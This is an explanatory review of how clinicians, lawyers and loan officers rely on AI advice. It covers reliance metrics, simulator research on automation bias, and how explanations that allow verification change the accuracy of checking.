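# How clinicians, lawyers and lenders rely on AI advice, and what explanations and warnings do to their reasoning

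## What it means to rely on AI advice, and how reliance is measured

Clinicians, lawyers and lenders increasingly make decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. A radiologist opens a chest X-ray and sees a suggested diagnosis of pneumonia beside it and a coloured patch over the lower left lung. A lawyer preparing a motion has a research memo from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. The memo concludes that the claim is out of time and cites four cases. A loan officer opens an application and finds a risk score of 71 out of 100, with missed payments at the top of a list of reasons. The radiologist still signs the report, the lawyer signs the filing, and the loan officer approves or refuses the loan. Each can first check the advice against the scan, the case law or the file, or decide without checking.

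Reliance means acting on the advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) define it as a behaviour. The person either adheres to the AI's recommendation or overrides it by making a different final decision.

Trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that someone or something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Someone can rely on advice without trusting its source, or the reverse. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still judges the adviser's suggestion to be the best option available. The client may also trust the adviser but reject a particular suggestion. A loan officer with forty files to clear by five o'clock may follow a score she has little faith in.

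Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for recording people's decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at r = 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behavior. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and concluded that trust scores do not show whether people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

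### The four outcomes

The advice is right or wrong, and the person follows it or overrides it:

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person follows it | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| Person overrides it | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, illustrate overreliance with a doctor who accepts a wrong AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Underreliance would be the doctor who dismisses a correct one. (For a yes-or-no decision, overriding wrong advice always yields the right answer. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject the wrong one and still pick another wrong one.)

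According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), this case-by-case reading of appropriate reliance is common, but the literature has no settled definition. Some automation researchers call reliance appropriate whenever it produces the best overall results. On that view, an operator who is right 50% of the time should always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time, even when the machine is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues set a stricter test, which requires the person with advice to outperform both the person alone and the AI alone.

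Much of this disagreement depends on whether people can spot the AI's errors. If the errors are random and nothing in the case reveals them, nobody can tell which advice to override. The best policy is then to always follow the AI if it is more accurate on average than the person, and never to follow it if it is less accurate. Checking case by case helps only when there are detectable signs of a mistake, such as a citation that appears in no law report.

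Automation bias, a term from research on pilots, is the tendency to use an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It is one possible cause of overreliance, and the two are easily confused. A radiologist who studies a scan carefully and still agrees with a wrong suggestion has overrelied, but she hasn't shown automation bias. The bias leads to commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation despite contradictory information, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. Complacency, a related idea, is reduced monitoring of a system that is usually right.

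### Measuring reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final decisions that match the advice. It can overstate reliance because it includes decisions that the advice didn't change, such as when a radiologist had already spotted the pneumonia before seeing the software's result.

To tell whether advice changed a person's answer or merely matched it, experimenters use a design borrowed from research on human advisers. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. For estimates on a scale, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. A loan officer who puts the risk of default at 10%, sees an AI estimate of 30% and settles on 25%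 has moved 15 of the 20 percentage points, a weight of 0.75. Both measures are descriptive, in the terms of *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), because they measure how much people moved toward the advice but not whether they should have.

Schemmer and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the disagreements according to who was right. That gives two rates:

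- Correct switching: among cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer. Their name for it is relative AI reliance.
- Correct holding: among cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer. They call this relative self-reliance.

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 scans for a yes-or-no finding, first alone and then with advice from an AI. Her first answer and the AI's are both right on 55 scans and both wrong on 5. Only the AI is right on 30, and only she is right on the other 10. She therefore scores 65% alone, and the AI scores 85%. When the AI disagrees with her, she switches to its answer on 21 of the 30 scans where it is right (70%) and keeps her own on 4 of the 10 where she is right (40%). If she never changes an answer that the AI confirms, she ends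 with 55 + 21 + 4 = 80 right answers.

A more stubborn colleague who made the same first judgements now gets the same scans and advice, as does a third reader who always accepts the advice.

| | Correct switching | Correct holding | Final decisions matching the advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 21 of 30 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 87% | 80% |
| Stubborn colleague | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 75% | 80% |
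| Accepts everything | 30 of 30 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 100% | 85% |

The first two radiologists are equally accurate, but they need different help. The first introduced six errors into reports that would have been right without the software, while her colleague introduced none but left fifteen of his own mistakes uncorrected. The reader who checks nothing has the highest accuracy, because this AI is much more accurate than the people using it. An experiment that reports only accuracy could therefore count a fall in checking as an improvement.

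Even "overreliance rate" is ambiguous. The first radiologist gave up a right answer for a wrong one 6 times. Her rate is 15% if this is divided by all 40 disagreements, as in a formula that Raees and Papangelis list, and 60% if it is divided by the 10 cases in which she was right and the AI was wrong. If the rate covers all the wrong advice she went along with, including the 5 scans on which she had already made the same mistake, it is 11 of 15, or 73%. Researchers disagree about whether to count cases like those five. The older convention includes them, but Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used the older convention, ten used the newer one, and two graded the AI's influence on each decision as beneficial or detrimental.

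Real data show the same masking. Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. People who saw highlighting switched correctly more often (38.9% against 29.6%, a difference at the edge of statistical significance), with no clear change in how often they held correctly (69.5% against 71.9%). Final accuracy was 56.3% with highlighting and 53.9% without, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. An explanation can also do well on one rate and poorly on the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw similar examples switched correctly more often than people who saw weighted features, but held correctly less often than people who saw no explanation.

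#### When nobody records a first answer

Measuring either rate requires a human-first procedure, in which the person commits to a judgement before seeing the advice. Much of the software in use is AI-first, showing the advice from the start. Schoeffer and colleagues worked out what one can infer from overall figures in that situation.

Suppose a person makes ten yes-or-no decisions with advice from an AI that is right on seven of them, and she follows seven of its recommendations and rejects the other three. If she follows the seven right ones, she gets all ten decisions right. Each wrong recommendation she follows in place of a right one makes two decisions wrong, so her accuracy could also be 80%, 60% or, at worst, 40%. If she cannot tell good advice from bad and follows 70% of it, her expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. More generally, if an AI does better than chance, a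 person who cannot tell its good advice from its bad will not, on average, beat the AI alone, however much of its advice she follows.

Frequent overriding also causes errors. If an AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows less than 80% of its advice will do worse than the AI alone, even if all the advice they follow is right.

They use the same arithmetic to show how two explanations could look equally good. An AI is right 70% of the time, and people start by following half its recommendations, regardless of whether they are right, which gives them an accuracy of 50%. One explanation cuts the share they follow to 30%, but they follow only correct recommendations, and their accuracy rises to 60%. Another raises the share to 90%, including every wrong recommendation, and their accuracy also rises to 60%.

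#### Costs of the two-step design

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice is the only direct way to see what the advice changed, but it also alters the behavior being studied. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess and defend it. A required first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice. Human-first experiments may therefore make AI-first software, which shows its advice from the start, look better than it is.

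Small samples are a further problem, especially for correct holding, because only the system's errors count towards that rate and good systems make few of them. Our radiologist's 4 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. Experimenters get round this by including more errors than the system would normally make. The hotel-review model was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues selected reviews so that it was right on only half. Someone whose adviser is wrong half the time may well treat it differently from a radiologist whose software is wrong one time in twenty.

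The choice of participants also limits what these experiments can show. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Such experiments can test a measure, but they are weak evidence of how often doctors or bankers overrely on AI.

### Kinds of explanation

An explanation here is anything shown with the advice to say why the system gave it. The main kinds, with an example of each:

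- A confidence score: "pneumonia, 87%".
- A heat map: a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the output.
- Similar cases: three earlier X-rays that resemble this one, each with its confirmed diagnosis.
- Weighted factors: "two missed payments, +14; eight years in the same job, −6" beside a credit score.
- A written rationale: a paragraph in the lawyer's memo on why the limitation period has expired.
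- Step-by-step reasoning: the date of the injury, the date the client discovered it, the statute that applies, the deadline that follows, and the conclusion.

Designers often combine confidence scores, explanations and links to sources. Warren and colleagues built a fact-checking interface that showed the AI's certainty as a percentage, a rationale written by an LLM, and source documents that users could open with one click. Some participants got a rationale for the verdict, while others got an explanation of why the system was uncertain, for instance because two documents disagreed.

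Explanations differ in how people can use them. A confidence score can suggest which cases deserve a second look but not what to check in them, whereas a heat map shows where to look. A lawyer can test a rationale by reading the cases it cites, but this takes time, and she may feel she has understood the point without doing so.

Explanations also differ in how closely they reflect the system's workings. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, and merely plausible if it only reads as though it does. Weighted factors and heat maps are usually calculated from the model, though the calculation may simplify. An LLM's rationale is more generated text, which can be fluent and sensible even if it doesn't describe how the LLM reached its answer. An explanation can also be better or worse than the advice it accompanies. For example, a system may give a wrong reason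 for a correct diagnosis, or a reason that looks fine for a wrong one.

### Oversight in EU and US law

Regulators rely on people to catch AI systems' errors. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the wording adopted in 2024, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to stay aware that they may accept the system's output automatically or rely on it too much, a tendency the text calls automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision for focusing on providers, the companies that develop the systems, and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The duty does not yet apply. Under amendments in force since July 2026, obligations for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026,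 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The National Law Review includes credit assessment among these systems. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives a date of 2 August 2028. US law addresses the problem through explanations. Some clinical decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance relevant to that condition in January 2026.

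## What simulator studies of pilots and operators found about automation bias

In the 1990s, psychologists used flight simulators to study automation bias. They could make an automated aid fail when they chose, leave the right answer visible elsewhere on the screen, and count how many people noticed. Such experiments are difficult to run in a hospital or a bank.

### Missing what the aid misses

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people on a computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first in detail. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a target centred while also moving fuel between tanks and watching four meters for out-of-range readings. Software did most of the meter-watching. Sixteen malfunctions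 occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to catch each one the software missed. The experimenters told them to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for half the group, and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The groups did not differ clearly in the first ten minutes. From the second block onwards, the alternating group caught significantly more of the malfunctions the software missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80% of these, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the experimenters switched the software off for the last 20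 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

Within the constant group, the software's level of reliability made no significant difference. People whose software missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were about as inattentive as people whose software missed two. But the subgroups were tiny, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, on the theory that people form a view of a device early and stop revising it when nothing changes.

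The complacency also depended on having other work to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant.

### Following the aid against the instruments

Those experiments measured only omission errors, and everyone in them had the software. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people with and without an aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the full numbers for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty undergraduates tracked a moving target, pressed a button as they passed points on a map, and responded to gauges that went into the red. Half also had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this half that the monitor could be wrong but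 the gauges and the map never were.

Out of 100 events, the monitor gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without alerts (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Almost a quarter followed all six.

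The published abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That holds for the events the monitor got wrong, but over the whole session the students with the monitor did better:

| Average number of correct responses | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the monitor was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 12 events on which it was silent or wrong (by subtraction) | 11.8 | 5.6 |
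| All 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The monitor added about eleven correct responses and led to the loss of about six others, a net gain of about five. Whether that is an improvement depends on which six were lost, because five extra waypoint calls would not make up for missing one engine fire.

Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, put pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpits through simulated flights in which automated systems failed or misled them. In one event, the system falsely reported an engine fire. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots had a reminder of five other indicators that would accompany a real fire, but virtually all of them shut the engine down anyway. In interviews, they said they would not shut down an engine on such a warning but would reduce it to idle. Mosier, Skitka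 and Heers also report that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If that happens in other professions, a doctor's sincere memory of checking a scan is weak evidence that she did.

None of these percentages is a general rate of automation bias. Of the aviation studies that Goddard and colleagues later reviewed, two found more commission errors than omission errors, while another found omission errors at 55% of opportunities and no commission errors.

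### What the researchers tried against it

Skitka's report describes a second experiment, with 144 students, that tested several remedies at once. Forty-eight students worked alone and the rest in pairs, with a co-pilot who shared responsibility for monitoring but also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. The researchers told one third of the crews that they could check the monitor's instructions against the gauges, and another third that they had to. The last third were also told that they had to, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how people make them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, much like the line under today's chatbots that tells users to check important answers.

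| Remedy | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Told they must verify | No significant change | No significant change (3.31 of 6, against 3.84 for "can verify") |
| Told they must verify, and taught about both errors | No significant change | Fewer (2.59 of 6) |
| "Verify" on the screen | No significant change | No significant change |
| A second crew member | No significant change | No significant change |

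Teaching people about the errors was the only measure that helped, and even the crews who were taught followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version. The evidence that the other measures failed is weaker than it looks. With 48 crews on each side of the comparison, the experiment would probably have missed the effect of a prompt that prevented half an error per crew. The co-pilots were students doing arithmetic, so the result is weak evidence about a trained colleague whose only job is to check.

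It makes sense that the teaching affected only commission errors. A wrong instruction can prompt someone who remembers the lesson to check the gauge, but when the monitor misses something, nothing happens to remind them.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Holding professional pilots accountable had no significant effect in the simulator. But when Mosier and colleagues went back through the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may make pilots check, or careful pilots may both check and feel responsible. In another experiment from the same group, people whom the researchers held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. The professional pilots may not have responded in the same way because they already felt as accountable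 as an experimenter could make them.

### Why people stop checking

A person may make a commission error because they never look at the gauge, or because they look at it and trust the computer more. Skitka tried to separate these two causes with written scenarios. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students knew how often each source was right (50%, 80% or about 90% of the time, in every combination) and chose which engine to shut down. They mostly went with the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car (69 students) and a nuclear plant (61 students) also showed no general preference for the automated source. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the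 gauges.

This was encouraging for designers, because getting someone to look at a gauge is easier than changing which source they believe. But a student with both readings and their reliabilities printed on a page is in a very different situation from someone flying with one hand on a joystick. In the car and nuclear scenarios, people also tended to follow whichever source called for action, even when it was less reliable. The wrong instructions in the earlier simulator work also called for an action, while the gauges generally called for none or for a different one, so some of what the experimenters counted as deference to the computer may have been a preference for acting.

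Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this literature in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. On their account, people have limited attention and move it away from whatever seems to be working without them. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, the habit gets stronger. This appears as complacency when someone monitors a system and as automation bias when someone makes a decision with an aid. They describe three routes to a commission error: not looking at the contradictory information, looking at it without taking it in, and taking it in but discounting it. The second route makes it hard to prove that a check took place, because a log showing that a radiologist opened the earlier scan, or an eye-tracker showing that she looked at the right spot, doesn't establish that she weighed what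 was there.

They also concluded that expertise and practice do not remove the problem. In one experiment they cite, pilots with about 440 hours of flying detected more automation failures than non-pilots, but both groups were complacent. In another, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When it failed near the end of the session, far fewer of them spotted the conflict than when they worked without it.

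Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it, but can automate only the parts they understand well enough to specify. The operator is left to watch for failures and step in when something unusual happens. People are bad at watching for long periods when little happens. Stepping in is the hardest part of the job, and operators no longer get the daily practice that used to prepare them for it. Bainbridge concluded that operators of highly automated plants need more training than their predecessors, even though they appear to do less.

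The two accounts call for different remedies. Redirecting someone's attention at the right moment should fix a lapse of attention, but a person who has lost the skill may look straight at the problem and fail to recognise it. Short simulator sessions provide little evidence about lost skill. In a companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues automated a task for ten minutes and then handed it back. They found no lasting harm to performance, but ten minutes is too short to lose a skill. Evidence on skill has to come from people who have worked with a system for months, as some clinicians now have.

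People's performance also depends on how much of the job the system does. A system can collect information, analyse it, recommend or choose an action, and carry the action out. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that as automation did more of this, people performed better in normal running but coped worse when it failed. The harm was most likely once a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. For a lender, that is roughly the difference between software that lists an applicant's missed payments and software that recommends refusal. However, most of the experiments were about controlling or supervising a process, so applying the same boundary to medicine or law is a reasonable guess.

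### Medicine before machine learning

Long before hospitals had systems trained on millions of images, they had computerised decision aids that mostly applied rules written by experts, such as an alert when a patient's new drug interacts with one they already take. In *Automation Bias* (2012), Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies from healthcare and other fields and found that, as in the simulator, the aids improved decisions overall but also led some users to replace a correct decision of their own with a wrong one.

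The studies found that people relied more on advice when they had less experience, less confidence in their own judgement or a heavier workload. These people also have the most to gain from a good aid, so the finding does not justify taking it away from them. There was less evidence on how the design of an aid affects reliance. One study found that people followed prominently displayed advice more often, whether or not it was correct, while another suggested that prominence mattered little. One found that users who knew how a system reasoned adjusted their reliance on it. This single result is an early hint that explanations might help.

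Lyell and colleagues brought the simulator design into medicine in *Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 medical students to use simulated software to prescribe for a series of fictional patients. The software gave correct alerts in some cases, incorrect alerts in others, and no alerts in the rest, so each kind of advice could be compared with unaided prescribing. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors. When the software failed to warn of a real problem, students missed it more often than when they had no alerts at all. When it raised a false alarm, many of them acted on it. These errors again came from not checking the software's advice, since the students could have looked up the right answer in a drug reference.

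Nguyen (2024) cites this experiment in *ChatGPT in Medical Education* to argue that medical students are especially prone to automation bias and may carry the habit into practice. Goddard's review gives some support to the first claim. The results with pilots and air-traffic controllers suggest that experience alone will not eliminate the bias.

### From watching gauges to judging one case

A cockpit aid monitors instruments continuously, and the crew must notice when the aid goes wrong. A diagnostic or legal tool usually gives advice about one case to someone already looking at it. If complacency only sets in when people neglect a background task, the simulator findings might not apply to a radiologist reading one scan.

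*Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the human-factors and healthcare literatures and found automation bias in some single tasks, although it was usually thought to occur only when people do several things at once. In these cases the task was diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. Difficulty of checking could therefore lead to the same bias that competing tasks produced in the simulator. A lawyer may not read every case a memo cites, even when reviewing that memo is her only task.

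The findings on omission errors apply most readily where software screens material before a person sees it. A program that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram but leaves a tumour unmarked fails in the same way as the monitor that gave no alert. So does a research memo that omits the one precedent against the client, with no sign that anything is missing.

The findings on commission errors are harder to apply outside the simulator, because the students had gauges they knew were always right. A radiologist reading a scan has no such reference, so she may agree with a wrong suggestion after studying the image properly and finding it ambiguous. An experimenter who counts only wrong decisions will treat her the same as a colleague who never looked. Legal citations are closer to the simulator case, since a lawyer can look up whether a judgment exists and whether the memo describes it accurately.

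Feedback also differs between the simulator and professional work. In Parasuraman's experiment, the pointer returned to the centre as soon as someone caught a fault. A loan officer may wait two years to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and will never learn whether an applicant she refused would have repaid. People who rarely see an aid's errors have little reason to start checking it, so complacency could be worse in these settings than in the simulator. But I would not extend the result on constant reliability to these settings without direct evidence, and nobody should deliberately make a clinical tool less reliable at times to keep its users alert.

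### When not checking is sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't show that a person was complacent. Even an ideal monitor, dividing attention perfectly between several tasks, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails. To show complacency, a researcher has to establish that the person checked less often than they should have. Checking takes time, and if an aid is nearly always right, that time may be better spent on other tasks.

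A simple version of the calculation is that a check is worth making when

*chance the advice is wrong × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check.*

Suppose a wrong credit decision loses £2,000, and a careful check of the file catches 60% of wrong scores but costs £20 of the loan officer's time. If 5% of scores are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × £2,000 = £60 per file and is well worth it. If 1% are wrong, checking saves £12 and is not worth it. (This leaves out cases where checking leads her to overturn a correct score.) In the second situation, a sensible officer follows every score. An experimenter who looked only at the files with wrong scores would record an overreliance rate of 100%.

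The objection is not enough to dismiss the simulator results, though it does weaken a bare count of errors. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and had them on the same screen. If they had been saving their attention for the tracking task, they should have tracked better than students without the monitor, but they did not do so significantly, and they didn't find the session any easier. In Parasuraman's experiment, people whose software missed seven of every 16 malfunctions had an obvious reason to watch the meters, and the group that watched them more closely did not track significantly worse. It is hard to see what the others gained by looking away. Neither experiment specified how bad a missed event was compared with a poorly tracked target, so the results don't show exactly how much checking would have been right.

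To tell bias from sensible delegation, a study has to record more than final decisions:

- What the person would have decided on the same cases without the aid.
- Which information they opened or looked at, compared with what they needed to verify the advice.
- How accurate the aid was, and what the person knew about its accuracy.
- What a check cost in time or in performance on other work, and what each kind of error would cost.

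Researchers can also learn more by changing one of these quantities during the study and watching how people respond. Someone who is delegating sensibly should check more when the aid gets worse, when a mistake would do more harm, or when checking becomes quicker. It is much harder to defend someone who keeps accepting the advice at the same rate after learning that it is now wrong twice as often on cases that take ten seconds to check.

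## Why people accept advice unchecked, and what an explanation could change

The simulator researchers traced most overreliance to people no longer looking at the gauges. But a radiologist may accept a wrong diagnosis from software even while looking at the only scan on her screen. She may think checking isn't worth the effort, or the software's answer may have anchored her own. A fluent explanation may make her feel she understands the case, or she may fear being blamed if she overrides the software and is wrong. An explanation that helps with one of these problems can make another worse.

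### Effort, anchoring, fluency and blame

Checking takes effort, and people skip it when it is rarely worth it, as they did in the simulator. If effort is the obstacle, an explanation should help a loan officer when it shortens the check. It makes no difference if she never reads it, or if reading it takes as long as reading the file. In many experiments, explanations failed to improve decisions, and *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, notes that some researchers blame people's failure to engage with the explanations.

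Anchoring is the pull of an early figure or answer on later judgement. A loan officer who sees a 30% risk of default before opening the file may read every page and still settle too close to 30%. The same advice should then move her less if it arrives after she has formed her own view. Making the advice easier to check would not remove the pull. An explanation shown with the advice could strengthen it, because she would read the argument for one answer before considering any other.

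A person's own first guess can also be an anchor. Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Tejeda and colleagues (2022) in which people classified everyday images with help from an AI that was right 59% of the time. Participants who answered before seeing the advice followed it less often, at a rate closer to the AI's accuracy. They were still less accurate than participants who saw the advice from the start, so reducing the influence of advice doesn't guarantee better judgement.

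Fluent writing can also make a reader feel that she has understood the matter when she has tested nothing. If this feeling leads people to accept advice, a well-written explanation should increase agreement with both right and wrong advice, even when its reasons are poor. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, including one in which its quality made no difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns of the same unjustified confidence.

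Expertise may offer some protection against accepting poor advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated answers from three LLMs to 30 medical questions from the public. The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and their ratings differed clearly between the models. The lay people rated trustworthiness and clarity, and gave all three models similarly good marks. This is only weak evidence, because the groups were very small and rated different qualities. Even professionals may lack this protection outside their specialty, so a lawyer reading a memo on an unfamiliar area of law may judge it more as the lay people did than as the doctors did.

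Finally, overriding the software can expose a professional to more blame than following it. A doctor who follows wrong advice can point to the software, but if she wrongly overrides it, the record shows that she rejected the right answer. Suppose that in a yes-or-no decision, being wrong after an override is three times as bad for her as being wrong along with the software. To protect herself, she should override only when she is more than 75% sure that the software is wrong. If a wrong yes and a wrong no do equal harm, her patients would want her to override whenever she is more than 50% sure.

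A doctor who expects to be blamed for overriding the AI may check its advice properly, conclude that it is probably wrong, and follow it anyway. Making the advice easier to check would help her only if the check left her nearly certain that the advice was wrong. A persuasive explanation in the record could make an override look more reckless, while a visible mistake in the explanation would give her a defence. Employers and courts can also create the opposite incentive by blaming people who follow bad advice, and researchers have studied how mock jurors assign blame.

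### The arithmetic of checking

Whatever the cause, an explanation affects accuracy by changing how much wrong advice people catch and how much right advice they overturn. Take a professional who could follow the AI on every case but checks its advice instead, and let

- *p* be the share of the advice that is right,
- *d* the share of wrong advice that she catches,
- *r* the chance that her replacement answer is right when she catches wrong advice,
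- *f* the share of right advice that she wrongly overturns.

If she followed everything, her accuracy would be *p*. Checking corrects a share (1 − *p*)*dr* of all cases and spoils a share *pf*. Her gain over following the AI is therefore

*(1 − p)dr − pf.*

Suppose a radiologist catches half of the software's errors (*d* = 0.5), finds the right diagnosis in 80% of those cases (*r* = 0.8) and overturns 4% of its right answers (*f* = 0.04). If the software is right 90% of the time, it makes ten errors in 100 scans. She catches five and corrects four, but she also overturns 3.6 of the 90 right answers, for a net gain of 0.4 correct cases. If the software is right 80% of the time, she corrects eight errors and overturns 3.2 right answers, for a net gain of 4.8. If it is right more than about 91% of the time, her checking would lower accuracy.

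If the advice comes with a persuasive explanation, she becomes more willing to accept it, right or wrong. She catches only 30% of the errors but overturns only 1% of the right answers. The table compares this with an explanation that lets her quickly see whether the diagnosis is right. I assume that with that explanation she catches 80% of the errors and still overturns 1% of the right answers.

| | Gain per 100 scans, AI right 90% of the time | AI errors caught | Gain per 100 scans, AI right 80% of the time | AI errors caught |
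|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.4 | 5 of 10 | 4.8 | 10 of 20 |
| Persuasive explanation | 1.5 | 3 of 10 | 4.0 | 6 of 20 |
| Explanation she can check | 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 12.0 | 16 of 20 |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy with the better software and lowers it with the worse, although the radiologist catches fewer errors in both cases. With these numbers, it raises accuracy whenever the software is right more than about 84% of the time. A hospital that tested the explanation on the better system and measured only accuracy would keep using it. If a new scanner later reduced the software's accuracy to 80%, the hospital's radiologists would miss 14 errors in every 100 scans, compared with ten without the explanation.

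The formula gives every error the same weight and leaves out the time that checking takes. A lender who loses far more from a default than from turning away a good customer would have to weight the two terms differently.

Real people can do much worse than this radiologist. Schoeffer and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2021) on predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and its predictions came with explanations. Based on Schoeffer and colleagues' figures, participants caught about 13% of the wrong predictions and overturned about 15% of the right ones. Following every recommendation would have made them about six percentage points more accurate.

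A short trial can hide this. Suppose an AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases, and someone follows seven of its recommendations, chosen at random, and reverses the other three. She still has an 18% chance of getting more cases right than the AI.

The value of catching an error also depends on whether the person can find the right answer herself. A doctor who learns from an explanation that the AI's diagnosis is wrong still has to work out the correct one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, sorting images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell whether it is right. With the AI, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%.

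### When an explanation lets someone verify the answer

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI's answer is that a maze has a route to the exit, and its explanation is a drawing of that route. Finding a route may take minutes, but checking the drawn one takes seconds, and anyone can see if it runs through a wall. The person can then accept good answers quickly and spend her effort on the mazes where the AI failed. In the formula, *d* rises and *f* falls.

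Partial verification would probably still help, since an AI that highlighted 90% of the route would save the person much of the work. Verification can also be one-sided, because a drawn route that hits a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. And if the question changes slightly, a single route may no longer be enough to check the answer. If the AI recommends the nearest of three exits, a route to that exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need to see the shortest route to each of the three.

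Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In all five tasks where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, showing the AI's answer and a confidence score without the explanation had the same result. The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves after the results were public. The five successful tasks were also limited to mazes, in the work of Vasconcelos and colleagues, and trivia or other question answering. Professional decisions seldom have an answer that is so easy to recognise as right.

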